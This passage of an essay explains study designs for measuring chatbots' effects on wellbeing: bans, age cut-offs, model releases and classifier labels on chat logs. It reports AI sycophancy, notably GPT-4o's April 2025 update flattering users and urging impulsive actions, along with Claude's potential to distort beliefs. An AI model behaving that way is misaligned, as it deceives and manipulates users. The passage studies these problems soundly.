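If 40 percent of those users get round the ban, the change in the national average falls to 0.006 SD. A survey of 10,000 people has a typical sampling error of 0.01 SD, so even a survey that large would probably not detect the change. Ordinary events could easily move the average by more. A study that found no effect of the Italian ban on national wellbeing would therefore not rule out a meaningful effect on ChatGPT's users.

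Researchers can reduce this dilution by studying a group that uses chatbots more. If 60 percent of university students use the product, the same effect on each user shifts the students' average by 0.06 SD. The ban should not be able to change who belongs to the group, and researchers need the group's earlier averages in the donor countries as well.

A developer could study only its own users. OpenAI could have surveyed random samples of Italian, French and Spanish account holders every month, then compared the Italians with a mixture of the French and Spanish users after the ban. It would have had to send the survey by email, because the Italians' conversations stopped when the ban began and chat logs could not have been used to measure how they were doing after that.

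Averages for the whole population do have one advantage, which is that they include effects on non-users. Suppose the 10 percent who lose the chatbot start ringing their friends again, and this raises everyone else's wellbeing by 0.01 SD. The average then rises by

0.10 × 0.1 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.019 SD

which is almost twice the effect on users alone. A survey of account holders would miss the second part.

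### Donors that have chatbots too

Most people would rather know what the arrival of chatbots did than what a four-week ban did. The donor pool is a serious problem for that question because ChatGPT reached most countries at the same time. The exceptions that Kreitmeir and Raschky list include China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and a mixture of those countries is unlikely to show how Italians would have felt in 2026 without chatbots. Some people there also use chatbots anyway, through VPNs or local services.

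Researchers could instead use countries where chatbots are less common as donors, but the estimate would reflect only the effect of the difference in use. Suppose chatbots lower each user's wellbeing by 0.1 SD and half the people in the exposed country use them. Average wellbeing there falls by 0.05 SD. If 40 percent of people in the donor countries use them, the donors' average falls by 0.04 SD, and the estimated harm is only 0.01 SD.

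Abadie and colleagues expected contamination of this kind to shrink their estimate. If some donor states had reduced smoking through smaller tax rises, California's programme would look less effective than it was. With chatbots, contamination could even reverse the sign, because the effect on each user may differ between countries. Say it is −0.05 SD in the exposed country and −0.1 SD in the donors. With the same levels of use, the estimate is

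(0.50 × −0.05) − (0.40 × −0.1) = −0.025 + 0.04 = +0.015 SD

and a harmful product appears to be good for people.

France can serve as a donor for studying Italy's ChatGPT ban even though ChatGPT is widely used there, because French users show what Italians would have been doing without the ban. France would be a contaminated donor only if the ban affected people there, for instance by making French users worry about their privacy and use ChatGPT less.

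Staggered launches could provide better donors for studying the effect of a chatbot's arrival. According to Bonabi and colleagues, Bard reached Europe in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024, after both had launched elsewhere. Countries that don't yet have a particular chatbot can serve as donors for those that do, until it launches there too. People in both groups could already use ChatGPT by then, so comparing them could show only the effect of adding another chatbot. Statistical agencies could prepare for the next late launch or ban by running a short monthly survey on wellbeing and which chatbots people use.

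## When does a model change or a cut-off give a valid regression discontinuity?

When Character.AI closed open-ended chat to under-18s on 25 November 2025, a user who had turned 18 the day before could carry on, but one who would turn 18 the day after could not. Two days of age hardly affect how lonely or content people are, so if wellbeing differs sharply between users just under 18 and users just over, the rule is a likely reason. A regression discontinuity compares people in this way, just above and just below a cut-off that decides who is exposed.

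### Measuring the jump

The number that decides who is exposed, here age, is the running variable. Call it X, call the cut-off c, and let D be 1 for people at or above the cut-off and 0 for everyone below it. The researcher keeps only people within a certain distance of the cut-off, known as the bandwidth, and fits a straight line on each side:

Y = β₀ + τD + β₁(X − c) + β₂(X − c)D + ε

The estimated effect is τ, the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. The formula is the same as for segmented regression, with a person's age in place of the date. The slopes allow for ordinary differences between younger and older users.

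Suppose a survey measures life satisfaction from 0 to 10. At age 18, the line fitted to people below the cut-off reaches 6.9, and the line fitted to people above it reaches 7.2. In a sharp design, everyone over the cut-off has access to the chatbot and nobody under it does. Access then raises life satisfaction by 0.3 points for people at the cut-off.

In a fuzzy design, the cut-off changes only the chance of having access. Perhaps 10 percent of users just under 18 get round the ban, and only 70 percent of those just over 18 have access because the rest haven't passed an age check. The same jump of 0.3 points now comes from a 60-point difference in access, so the effect of access is

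0.3 / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.5 points

This is the same instrumental-variable ratio, with a birthday in place of a random invitation. It needs the same exclusion assumption and applies only to compliers, the people whose access depends on which side of the cut-off they are on.

### Why nobody needs an earlier score

The main assumption is continuity: without the rule, average wellbeing would have changed smoothly across the cut-off. People born a day apart should, on average, have had the same wellbeing before they first opened a chatbot and the same history of using one since. The selection difference therefore shrinks to zero at the cut-off, even though nobody measured it. If wellbeing scores from before the rule exist, they can be used as a check, because they shouldn't jump at the cut-off.

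However, the result describes only people near the cut-off. A jump in outcomes at age 18 is weak evidence about 13-year-olds, whom parents may worry about more. If the rule bans existing users, the jump also shows only the effect of losing the chatbot.

### How close is close enough?

A wide bandwidth includes more people, but a straight line may fit a long stretch of life badly. Suppose life satisfaction is flat until 18 and doesn't jump at the birthday. It then rises slowly at first and then faster, by 0.15 times the square of the years since the birthday. A straight line fitted to the over-18s will start too low and create a false drop at the cut-off.

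The table assumes 10,000 people within two years on each side, evenly spread by age, whose scores vary around the curve with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Bandwidth | False jump | Typical sampling error | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | −0.10 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 1 year | −0.03 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 6 months | −0.01 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

One year is the best bandwidth here. In real data nobody knows the true curve, so statistical software estimates it and picks the bandwidth that should make the combined error smallest. Researchers should also show the result at half and double that bandwidth. If the effect appears only at the widest bandwidth, it probably comes from a badly fitted curve.

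### People who move across the line

The comparison fails if people can choose their side. Imagine 1,000 accounts with a stated age just under 18 and 1,000 just over, both averaging 7.0 for life satisfaction. The younger group includes 200 devoted users who average 6.0, while the other 800 average 7.25. When the company announces a ban, those 200 change their birth dates and join the older group. The averages become

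- just under 18: 7.25
- just over 18: (1,000 × 7.0 + 200 × 6.0) / 1,200 = 6.83

Having access now seems to lower life satisfaction by 0.42 points, although the chatbot has had no effect. A density test can detect this sorting by comparing the number of people on each side of the cut-off. A sudden step from 800 to 1,200 would be hard to explain without sorting. The test would miss sorting if equal numbers moved in each direction, so researchers should also check whether traits such as sex or past use change abruptly at the cut-off.

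### Using a release date as the cut-off

A model's release date could serve as a cut-off, since a company may move hundreds of millions of people to a new model in a day. The running variable is then time. *Regression Discontinuity in Time* (Hausman and Rapson, 2018) explains why this design, which has become common in environmental and energy economics, is weaker than a comparison around a birthday or a test score.

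When the cut-off is a date, the same users are on both sides of it, so chance doesn't sort them into two groups. They also all experience the same news, weather and holidays. With an age cut-off, a researcher can survey thousands of people born on nearby days, whose good and bad luck averages out. But if a frightening news story breaks the day after a model's release, surveying ten times as many users won't remove its effect. The density test doesn't help with dates either, because each day occurs exactly once.

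Neighbouring days are also correlated, so the immediate effect may differ from the lasting one. Say a new model directly adds 0.2 percentage points to the share of distressed conversations each day, and 60 percent of any rise carries over to the next day. The total rise is 0.2 points on the first day, 0.32 on the second and 0.39 on the third, and it levels off at 0.5. A very narrow window would give an estimate of 0.2 points, while a wider one would give a mixture of the daily rises.

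A wider window also takes in other events. Diebold (2017), commenting on Hausman and Rapson's work, considers narrow windows fairly credible where data arrive rapidly, as with share prices. Diebold calls wide windows "very challenging, but not hopeless", because the researcher must model everything else that was changing. Chat logs also arrive every second, but comparing one hour with the next would mostly pick up the difference between afternoon and evening, and loneliness may take weeks to change.

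Outside researchers often have too little data to use a narrow window. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit reactions to model releases, the shortest window for DeepSeek R1 contained only 24 posts from before the release, so one post more or less on a topic would shift that topic's share by about 4 percentage points. The study had more data for GPT-5, and results from a window of about nine days correlated 0.78 with the main results. That is reassuring about the choice of window, but a news story in the first nine days would affect both sets of results.

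The product may also change again without a new name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of GPT-5 through its developer interface in early October 2025 with another project's results from mid-August. GPT-5's balance between harmful and protective behaviour had completely reversed, while GPT-4o's had stayed about the same. Differences between the two test runs could explain part of this, but a researcher who averages over the two months after a release still can't assume that users had the same chatbot throughout.

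Hausman and Rapson's augmented method helps control for predictable patterns. *Regression Discontinuity in Time*, a textbook chapter with the same name as their article, describes adding a step to the local regression to control for confounders. With chat data, the analyst could remove the usual effects of weekdays and holidays, then look for a jump close to the release. The method can't remove the effect of a one-time event.

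*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) applied a related method, the regression kink design, to WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. This design looks for a change in slope at the cut-off instead of a jump. The study measured the variety of ideas in people's conversations, not their wellbeing. It also followed the most active 1 percent of users and tested whether variety was lower after more GPT version updates, allowing for time, language and each user's own habits. All six estimates were negative, but only two were statistically significant. The number of past updates can only rise, so any other trend that sped up over the same months could look like an effect of the updates.

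### Three days of flattery in April 2025

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 seems well suited to this design. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company hadn't announced the update beforehand, so users couldn't react early, and it withdrew the update within days. An effect that appeared with the update and disappeared with the rollback would be more convincing than a single jump.

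The calendar is much less helpful:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 16 April | OpenAI releases two other models, o3 and o4-mini |
| Sunday 20 April | Easter |
| Thursday 24 to Friday 25 April | The update reaches users |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 to Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI restores the earlier version |

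The update was fully in place for little more than a weekend. If researchers compare those days with the days just before, they will also measure the difference between weekends and weekdays. The previous weekend is a poor comparison too, because it was Easter. If they take ten days on each side, the earlier period includes the release of o3 and o4-mini, which Dai and colleagues list among OpenAI's major launches, and the later period includes the rollback and the publicity about it.

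ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so sampling error would be tiny if OpenAI used its own logs. But nearly everyone was exposed over the same weekend, so the company has only one weekend's evidence. The rollback offers a slightly better comparison because it reached free users before paying ones (The Decoder, 2025). OpenAI could compare the two groups during the few hours when only paying users still had the flattering version. That is long enough to see whether conversations changed, but probably not whether people became lonelier.

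The usual questionnaires would also be poor at detecting the effect. If flattery changed how people felt by 7 points on each of three days and had no later effect, scores on the WHO-5, which covers two weeks, should shift by only about 7 × 3/14, or 1.5 points. A daily mood question would work better, provided OpenAI had already been asking it in March. Neither measure would detect harm that appeared months later in someone who acted on bad advice that Saturday.

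Do and colleagues include this update in their catalogue of disruptions, but they report averages across events and give no separate estimate for it. OpenAI had a better opportunity to measure the update's effect before the launch, when it gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test. It looked at these users' ratings, preferences and usage, which suggested that they liked the model. If OpenAI had also asked both groups about their wellbeing and kept the test going for some weeks, it would have learned more than anyone can now learn from the release date.

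### Turning 18 on Character.AI

Age is a real running variable for Character.AI's ban on chat for under-18s, but the ban was phased in and covered only part of the product. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company announced the ban on 29 October 2025. It first limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day and planned to reduce that limit until the full ban, so November represents neither normal access nor a complete loss of chat. The ban removed conversation, but teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters.

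Researchers can't rely on the age in a user's Character.AI account. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, says that users enter their own birth date and can easily fake it. ParentsTogether, a campaign group, found that the company had no age check for new adult accounts. Adults could also be mistaken for minors. PiunikaWeb (2025) describes an 18-year-old subscriber who was warned about losing access. It adds that the checks started gradually in the United States, while users in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand reported no interruptions. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reports that the company judged age partly by which characters people chose. A user's estimated age could therefore depend on how attached they were to particular characters, such as those in a school romance.

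A household panel or a school survey with reliable birth dates would solve much of this. Researchers would use true age as the running variable and ask who had used Character.AI before the announcement. They would use a fuzzy design because some users give false birth dates and some adults are wrongly blocked. But they would need many former users, because everyone else in the survey would dilute the jump, as in a study of a national ban.

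Many other things change at 18, including legal rights and, for some people, school and home. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the jump that existed at 18 before the ban. *Correcting invalid regression discontinuity designs with multiple time period data* (2024) develops a general form of this method and illustrates it with the debts of Italian towns. Suppose people just over 18 scored 0.4 points higher than people just under 18 in early October, but only 0.1 points higher in December. The gap shrank by 0.3 points, which suggests that losing open-ended chat raised the younger group's scores by that much. This assumes that the other effects of turning 18 are the same in both months, even though December is near the winter holidays. Character.AI already restricted romantic and mature conversations for teenagers, so the comparison is between that teen version and no open-ended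 chat.

Another problem, which better records can't fix, is that banned users become eligible for access again when they turn 18. A user who was one day short of 18 when the ban began was eligible again the next day. If researchers classify people by their age on 25 November and survey them in March, those just below and just above the cut-off will have had almost the same access. If they instead classify people by their age on the day of the survey, they compare teenagers who are still banned with others who regained access the day before. The jump at the cut-off can then show only the immediate effect of regaining access. A questionnaire about the past two weeks would include days before access returned, so the researchers should ask only about today or yesterday.

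A kink design could estimate the effect of each additional month without chat. For people who were under 18 on 25 November, each month younger meant another month without chat, up to the date of the survey, while age made no difference to access for those already over 18. If life satisfaction in March rose by 0.05 points for each month younger among the first group and did not vary with age among the second, the estimate would be a gain of 0.05 points per month without chat. A change in slope is much harder to detect than a jump, so this design would need a very large survey.

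### Other lines inside the product

Companies apply many other cut-offs that outsiders never see. Some would suit a regression discontinuity much better than others, as this comparison with age 18 shows.

| Cut-off | Groups to compare | What else changes there | Outcome to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 18 on Character.AI | Former users just under and just over 18 | Legal rights, and sometimes school and home | Loneliness today or yesterday |
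| Estimated age in ChatGPT | Accounts with age scores just either side of the line | Adverts, study tools and a request to prove one's age | WHO-5 by email a month later |
| Account creation date | People who signed up just before and just after a new default | Publicity that attracts different people | WHO-5 and loneliness after six months |
| Message limit | People just under the limit and people who reach it | Offers to subscribe | Mood the next morning |
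| Safety score | Conversations just under and just over the score for switching models | Possibly a helpline message | Mood the next day |

**Estimated age.** ChatGPT predicts whether a user is under 18 from their account history, the times of day they are active, their patterns of use and their stated age, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). If it compares a score with a fixed threshold, the score gives the company a good running variable. Crossing the threshold doesn't coincide with turning 18. Users also can't see their scores, so they would find it hard to move just across the threshold.

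Many people near the threshold may be adults, however, because OpenAI chooses the safer teen version when it is unsure of someone's age. Suppose the threshold is a 20 percent chance of being under 18, and the predictions are accurate on average. Of every 100 people at the threshold, 80 would be adults. If half of those adults prove their age and leave the teen version, 40 adults and 20 teenagers remain in it. The estimate would mostly reflect the effect on adults whom the system had mistaken for teenagers.

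The researcher must also use the score from the day of the first decision. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that predictions can change over time, and the teen version may change how people use the product. If the researcher used a later score, the treatment could have affected which group people were in.

The result would apply to the whole package of teen settings, and a rise in wellbeing could come from any of them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) lists break reminders, homework prompts and a ban on romantic language, among other things, and OpenAI doesn't show adverts in these accounts. Using a verified eighteenth birthday as the cut-off would limit the comparison to real teenagers. But OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that parental controls end then too, and that users get about a week's notice, so someone who wants to discuss a forbidden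 topic may wait until their birthday.

**Account creation dates.** If a company switches on memory of past conversations for every account opened after noon on 1 March, but not for older ones, it creates two groups whose experience differs from the first day, possibly for months. A release that reaches everyone doesn't do this. The company can run the density test by counting sign-ups by the hour. If it advertises the feature and sign-ups surge after noon, the people who joined after the cut-off may differ from those who joined before it. A company that can pick an arbitrary hour could just as easily assign new accounts at random, so the design is mainly useful for studying changes already made.

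**Message limits** usually don't give a valid regression discontinuity. Suppose a free account allows 50 messages a day. Without the limit, 100 people would send 49 messages, 98 would send 50, and 900 would send more. With it, all 998 in the last two groups stop at 50. The people at 49 finished what they wanted to say, while most of those at 50 were cut off, including the heaviest users. The two groups would differ even if being cut off had no effect on anyone. Do and colleagues note that some limits on the companion app Chai became visible only when users ran into them. People can't ration their messages to stay under a limit they don't know about, but heavy users still end up at the limit.

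A limit based on earlier behaviour could work better. If the company slowed down everyone who had sent more than 300 messages the week before, and nobody knew the rule in advance, people at 299 and 301 would be comparable. Once users learned the rule, some would stop at 299 and the company would need a new threshold.

If ChatGPT switches emotional conversations to another model whenever a safety classifier's score passes 0.80, users whose conversations score 0.79 and 0.81 should be about equally distressed, and they can't aim for one side of the cut-off. The classifier doesn't have to be good at recognising distress, because its score only has to determine which model replies, and the researcher measures wellbeing separately.

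A conversation that scores 0.79 now may score 0.85 a minute later, so the analyst should classify it by the first message that scores close to the threshold and treat later switches as part of a fuzzy design. Switching models in one conversation probably has a small effect on how the user feels the next day, but a company with hundreds of millions of users may have enough cases near the threshold to detect it. If a helpline message appears at the same score, the jump will combine the effects of the message and the new model. The company could estimate the two effects separately by setting one threshold at 0.80 and the other at 0.90.

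## What do classifier labels on chat logs measure?

Researchers who use a classifier's score as a cut-off still have to measure wellbeing separately. Using the labels as the outcome instead would be convenient, because developers can label millions of conversations without sending anyone a questionnaire. Some users' logs also go back to their first message, so if a "lonely" label measured loneliness, it would show how lonely those users had been since they signed up.

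But a label could stand for what a user wrote, how they felt while writing it, how their life is going, or what the chatbot has done to them. These can all differ within a single conversation, as some invented cases show:

| Conversation | Likely label | How the user feels | How their life is going | What the chatbot has done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A novelist drafts a suicidal character's farewell letter | Suicidal thoughts | Absorbed | Well | Improved a chapter |
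| A widower describes his wife's funeral | Grief | Sad, but glad to talk | Badly, though no worse than last month | Kept him company |
| A student who has stopped eating asks about a spreadsheet | None | Desperate | Badly | Saved an hour's work |
| A woman thanks the chatbot for confirming that her partner is manipulative | Gratitude | Relieved | Well, until she acts on it | Given her a false belief |

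### Labelling conversations that nobody reads

Developers use a language model to label conversations so that their staff don't have to read them. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 classifiers, each a written question that a model answers with "yes", "no" or "unsure". Five broad classifiers check for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low or high self-esteem, and possible dependence. The model answers narrower questions, such as whether the user is seeking support or whether ChatGPT used a pet name, only if a broad classifier gives a positive result, which saves a great deal of computing. The team, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, made about 36 million classifications of more than 3 million conversations and stored only the answers.

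*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, using graded labels to study what Anthropic calls disempowerment. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as most coding help. A larger one then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on whether they could distort the user's beliefs, lead the user to hand over moral judgements, or do the same for personal decisions. Anthropic puts the rate of severe potential at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for personal decisions. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential in at least one of these categories, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

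In 2026, Anthropic also let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each write questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations (Anthropic, 2026). The teams received counts and short descriptions of groups of similar conversations, but not the conversations themselves.

### Does the label describe what the user wrote?

A label can even misdescribe the text. *Who's in Charge?* includes a label for authority projection, which means treating the chatbot as a superior whose judgement outranks one's own. In some of the conversations given this label, users instead made Claude call *them* "Master". In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, a model labelled conversations by whether the user's task had been completed. When people checked the "incomplete" ones, many contained no task because the user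 had typed only something like "Hi", so the label was closer to a measure of whether the user had wanted anything specific.

The novelist is a common case because many people use chatbots to write fiction. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) removed creative writing before looking for emotional conversations. This excludes the novelist, but it also excludes anyone who describes their own despair through a character. A program can't reliably distinguish the two from the words alone, and a human reader may not be able to either.

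The labels also depend heavily on the question. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude will find a fault in every conversation if the question asks for one and doesn't allow the answer "none". Most of those faults would be trivial or imaginary. The instructions for describing groups of conversations also favour descriptions of harm, so agreeing with a user can be described as "uncritical sycophancy".

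Researchers would ordinarily spot such mistakes by reading some of the conversations, but nobody could do that in Anthropic's pilot. The outside teams therefore first tried their questions on WildChat, whose conversations are public. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that had worked on WildChat's conversations gave misleading categories on Claude's. After reading the descriptions produced by one of the Oxford team's questions, Anthropic removed all of that question's answers because it strongly suspected that the wording had made them misleading. A badly worded question would be much harder to notice if its answers were plausible.

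Developers can check labels against human ratings where users have agreed to share their conversations. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95 percent of Claude's ratings were within one level of a person's. That is an easy test to pass on a four-level scale, because a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) used a stricter measure, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1. Kappa was 0.57 between a model and the researchers and 0.61 among the researchers, so the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. But the people and the models were judging the same text, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show how the writer felt.

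### How did the user feel?

Anthropic's 2025 study of emotional conversations found that people's messages became slightly more positive as they went on. A model rated each message from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive), and the company compared the first three messages with the last three. If a woman opens by describing a row with her sister (−0.5) and closes by thanking Claude for its advice (+0.5), her score rises by a full point, but she may feel exactly as she did before. People usually state a problem at the start and are polite at the end. Anthropic acknowledges that opening with a problem could distort the results, and says that it measured only the language people used.

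The comparison also covered only conversations with at least six messages from the user, so it would miss someone who found Claude's first reply hurtful and closed the window. This is survivor bias again, within a single conversation. The result is still some evidence that conversations don't regularly spiral downwards, because a long downward spiral would probably show in the words. It is much weaker evidence that people left feeling better.

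The Oxford team found that people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warmer. Claude's warmth may have cheered them up, or cheerful people may have drawn warmer replies. The correlation may also come from the labelling, because Claude labelled both sides of each conversation. If it tends to label both sides of a friendly exchange as friendly, the two labels will be correlated even when the user's mood was unrelated to Claude's tone. Having separate models label the two sides, each seeing only one, would reduce this problem. As Anthropic points out, the published accuracy figures for its tool don't help here, because they come from labels for the topic of a conversation, not the user's emotional state.

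Labels for feelings may not be repeatable. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, had three models assess the same call-centre conversations several times. Only 31 of 213 measures met the team's reliability standards. Some of the others were stable when averaged over many conversations, so they might be good enough to compare large groups but not to judge how one caller feels.

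### How is the user's life going?

Asking people is the best way to find out whether labels reflect their lives. Phang and colleagues received 4,076 survey replies from ChatGPT users, but could compare answers with labels for only about 400, because they needed respondents who had spoken mostly English to ChatGPT. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations with labels such as loneliness and seeking support. However, the survey was mainly about how people saw ChatGPT and didn't include a standard wellbeing questionnaire, so its agreement with the labels shows that the labels reflect a friend-like relationship with the chatbot.

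The four-week trial that OpenAI ran with MIT did include such questionnaires. Participants who were lonelier at the start had more conversations that the same classifiers labeled emotional, and those with more social contact had fewer. Emotional dependence and problematic use showed no similar pattern, even though two of the five broad classifiers are meant to detect something very similar.

Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*. They collected the ChatGPT histories of 766 people who also completed the PHQ-8, the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts. A quarter of them had at least moderate symptoms of depression.

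| Share of conversations labelled as | Fewer symptoms | At least moderate symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Interpersonal problems | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Seeking support (in a subset rich in health topics) | 5.3% | 11.3% |

The differences are clear, but only on average. In a history of typical length, about 240 conversations, 2.2 percent is about five lonely conversations and 0.8 percent is about two. The researchers also tried to predict from language alone who had at least moderate symptoms. Their best model ranked a person with such symptoms above a person without them 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Of the people it flagged, 34 percent had such symptoms, compared with 25 percent of all participants. It missed about half of the people who had them.

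The weakness may come partly from timing, because the PHQ-8 covers two weeks and a chat history can cover years. Comparing only the last two weeks of each history would be fairer, but many people would have too few conversations in that time. A more basic problem is that Sehgal and colleagues compared different people at one time. To use labels in place of repeated questionnaires, a researcher needs to know that a person's labels change when their wellbeing does. A label can distinguish people who are usually lonely from people who usually aren't, yet stay the same when someone becomes less lonely.

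Silence is where labels are least informative. Imagine 1,000 people who each have ten conversations a week. One hundred of them are lonely and talk about it in half of their conversations, so the lonely share is

(100 × 5) / (1,000 × 10) = 5 percent

Then 50 of the lonely people stop using the chatbot, and the share falls to

(50 × 5) / (950 × 10) = 2.6 percent

Those 50 users may have made friends and stopped needing the chatbot, become too depressed to type, or moved to a companion app that flatters them more. The logs would be identical in all three cases, and a dashboard would show loneliness falling by almost half. The logs are just as ambiguous when someone keeps using the chatbot for work but stops mentioning how they feel.

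### What did the chatbot cause?

Sharma and colleagues call their main measure disempowerment *potential*. They compare it to a doctor's influence over a patient, which could do harm but usually doesn't. If a man asks Claude to write a message to his girlfriend and sends it unchanged, the conversation has potential for what they call action distortion, even if the message was exactly what he wanted to tell her.

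Signs that the potential had become real, such as a user coming back and expressing regret for sending the message, appeared in 0.018 percent of conversations for actions and 0.048 percent for beliefs. Both figures are probably underestimates, because the labels cover one conversation at a time and most people who regret a message have no reason to tell Claude in the same chat. If only one in ten did so, the true rate for actions would be 0.18 percent.

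False beliefs are harder still to detect, since people who hold them don't usually regret them. The program relied on remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which someone might also make after learning something true. To tell the difference, the model has to judge whether the belief is true, often with only the user's account to go on. Possible distortions were most often about what another person was thinking. Claude can recognise that an earlier Claude was too confident about the motives of a user's boss, but it can't check what those motives were.

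Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't show whether a conversation helped or harmed them. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. Approval was also above average when there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief. It was well below average when there were signs of actions or value judgements that the user didn't really endorse, but this is partly because the classifier often identified those cases by the user's regret. The ratings are good evidence that approval is a poor guide to harm, but they don't show that the conversations were harmful, since people may like a direct answer and also benefit from it.

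Some labels describe the chatbot's behaviour, and these are the easiest to misread as effects on people. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, ChatGPT showed more emotional cues with the more engaging voice than with the neutral one, but users did not clearly show more. A single "emotional conversation" rate covering both sides would have risen because the model was talking differently. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported that a model update had cut unsatisfactory replies to signs of emotional reliance by about 80 percent. That figure doesn't measure whether users became less reliant.

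The trial also gives a reason not to infer causes from ordinary logs. Among ChatGPT users at large, most of the emotional labels were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. When the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear evidence that voice led to more of these labels. Phang and colleagues conclude that people looking for an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

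### What the logs leave out

The same OpenAI report estimates that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users active in a given week, and 0.03 percent of messages, show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI looks for attachment that comes at the expense of things like real relationships or obligations, but a classifier can detect this only if the user mentions them. If a man has stopped seeing his friends and never brings them up, the log can't be used to distinguish him from someone who still sees them.

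A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over time. If the same 1.2 million people showed these signs every week, the total for a year would be 1.2 million. If they were different people each week, the total would be about 62 million, most of whom had a brief attachment. To find out which is closer to the truth, OpenAI would have to track accounts from week to week.

No log covers life before sign-up, and a user's first month is a poor substitute for a pre-exposure baseline. People may need time before they confide in a chatbot. Suppose a woman is lonely in 20 percent of her conversations throughout the year. In her first month she mentions it in a tenth of those, and by the sixth month in three tenths:

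- first month: 20% × 10% = 2 percent of conversations labelled lonely
- sixth month: 20% × 30% = 6 percent

It looks as if her loneliness has tripled since she started using the chatbot, when she has only become more open about it.

Logs also don't show most of what happens after a conversation. Anthropic says it built a tool that interviews people because its logs couldn't show how they used Claude's answers or felt about them. It also surveyed 2,000 Claude users. Like that survey, a company's logs leave out conversations with other companies' chatbots.

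Chat logs don't record people after they stop using the chatbot. Phang and colleagues followed heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months and fitted a trend to each person's labels. Most people's trends were flat or falling, while a small group's rose. But the published trends include only people with at least 14 days of use, roughly half of the heavy users. The team also couldn't tell whether a rising trend came from the model or from something in the person's life.

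Even the conversations that remain may not go back far. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied trends in conversations that users had chosen to rate. The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI had never studied emotional attachment among its users before its work with MIT began in late 2024, when ChatGPT was almost two years old.

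### Why did the rate rise?

Sharma and colleagues labelled more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. They used the same classification prompts for every month, so a change in the definitions can't explain the rise. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before June, and the new models may have caused the rise. But the rate climbed over several months instead of jumping at the release, and the users may have changed too.

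A simple model shows why the rate alone can't settle this. Say that 20 percent of conversations are personal and that Claude is too quick to agree in 20 percent of those, which makes 4 percent of all conversations. Any of these changes would raise the figure to 6 percent:

| What changes | Personal conversations | Share of them where Claude agrees too readily | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% | 4% |
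| The new model is more agreeable | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| More people join who want personal advice | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| The same people trust Claude with more of their lives | 30% | 20% | 6% |

Looking within personal conversations seems to single out the model, because the third column changes only in that case. Sharma and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that the rate had risen within the highest-risk subjects as well as overall. A shift between subjects therefore can't fully explain the rise, but a change in what people ask within a subject might. Someone who used to ask how to apologise to their husband may now ask whether to leave him, and Claude can do more harm in answering the second question, even if it behaves the same way. Signs of vulnerability among users also rose substantially. Users may have been worse off or more willing to talk about it, or more vulnerable people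 may have started rating conversations.

The ratings add a complication of their own. Of 1,000 rated conversations, suppose 40 have potential for disempowerment and 400 are complaints about faulty code. A better model arrives and the complaints fall to 80. The rate becomes

40 / (1,000 − 320) = 5.9 percent

without a single extra worrying conversation. Sharma and colleagues list this among the possible explanations and say they can't attribute the rise to any one cause.

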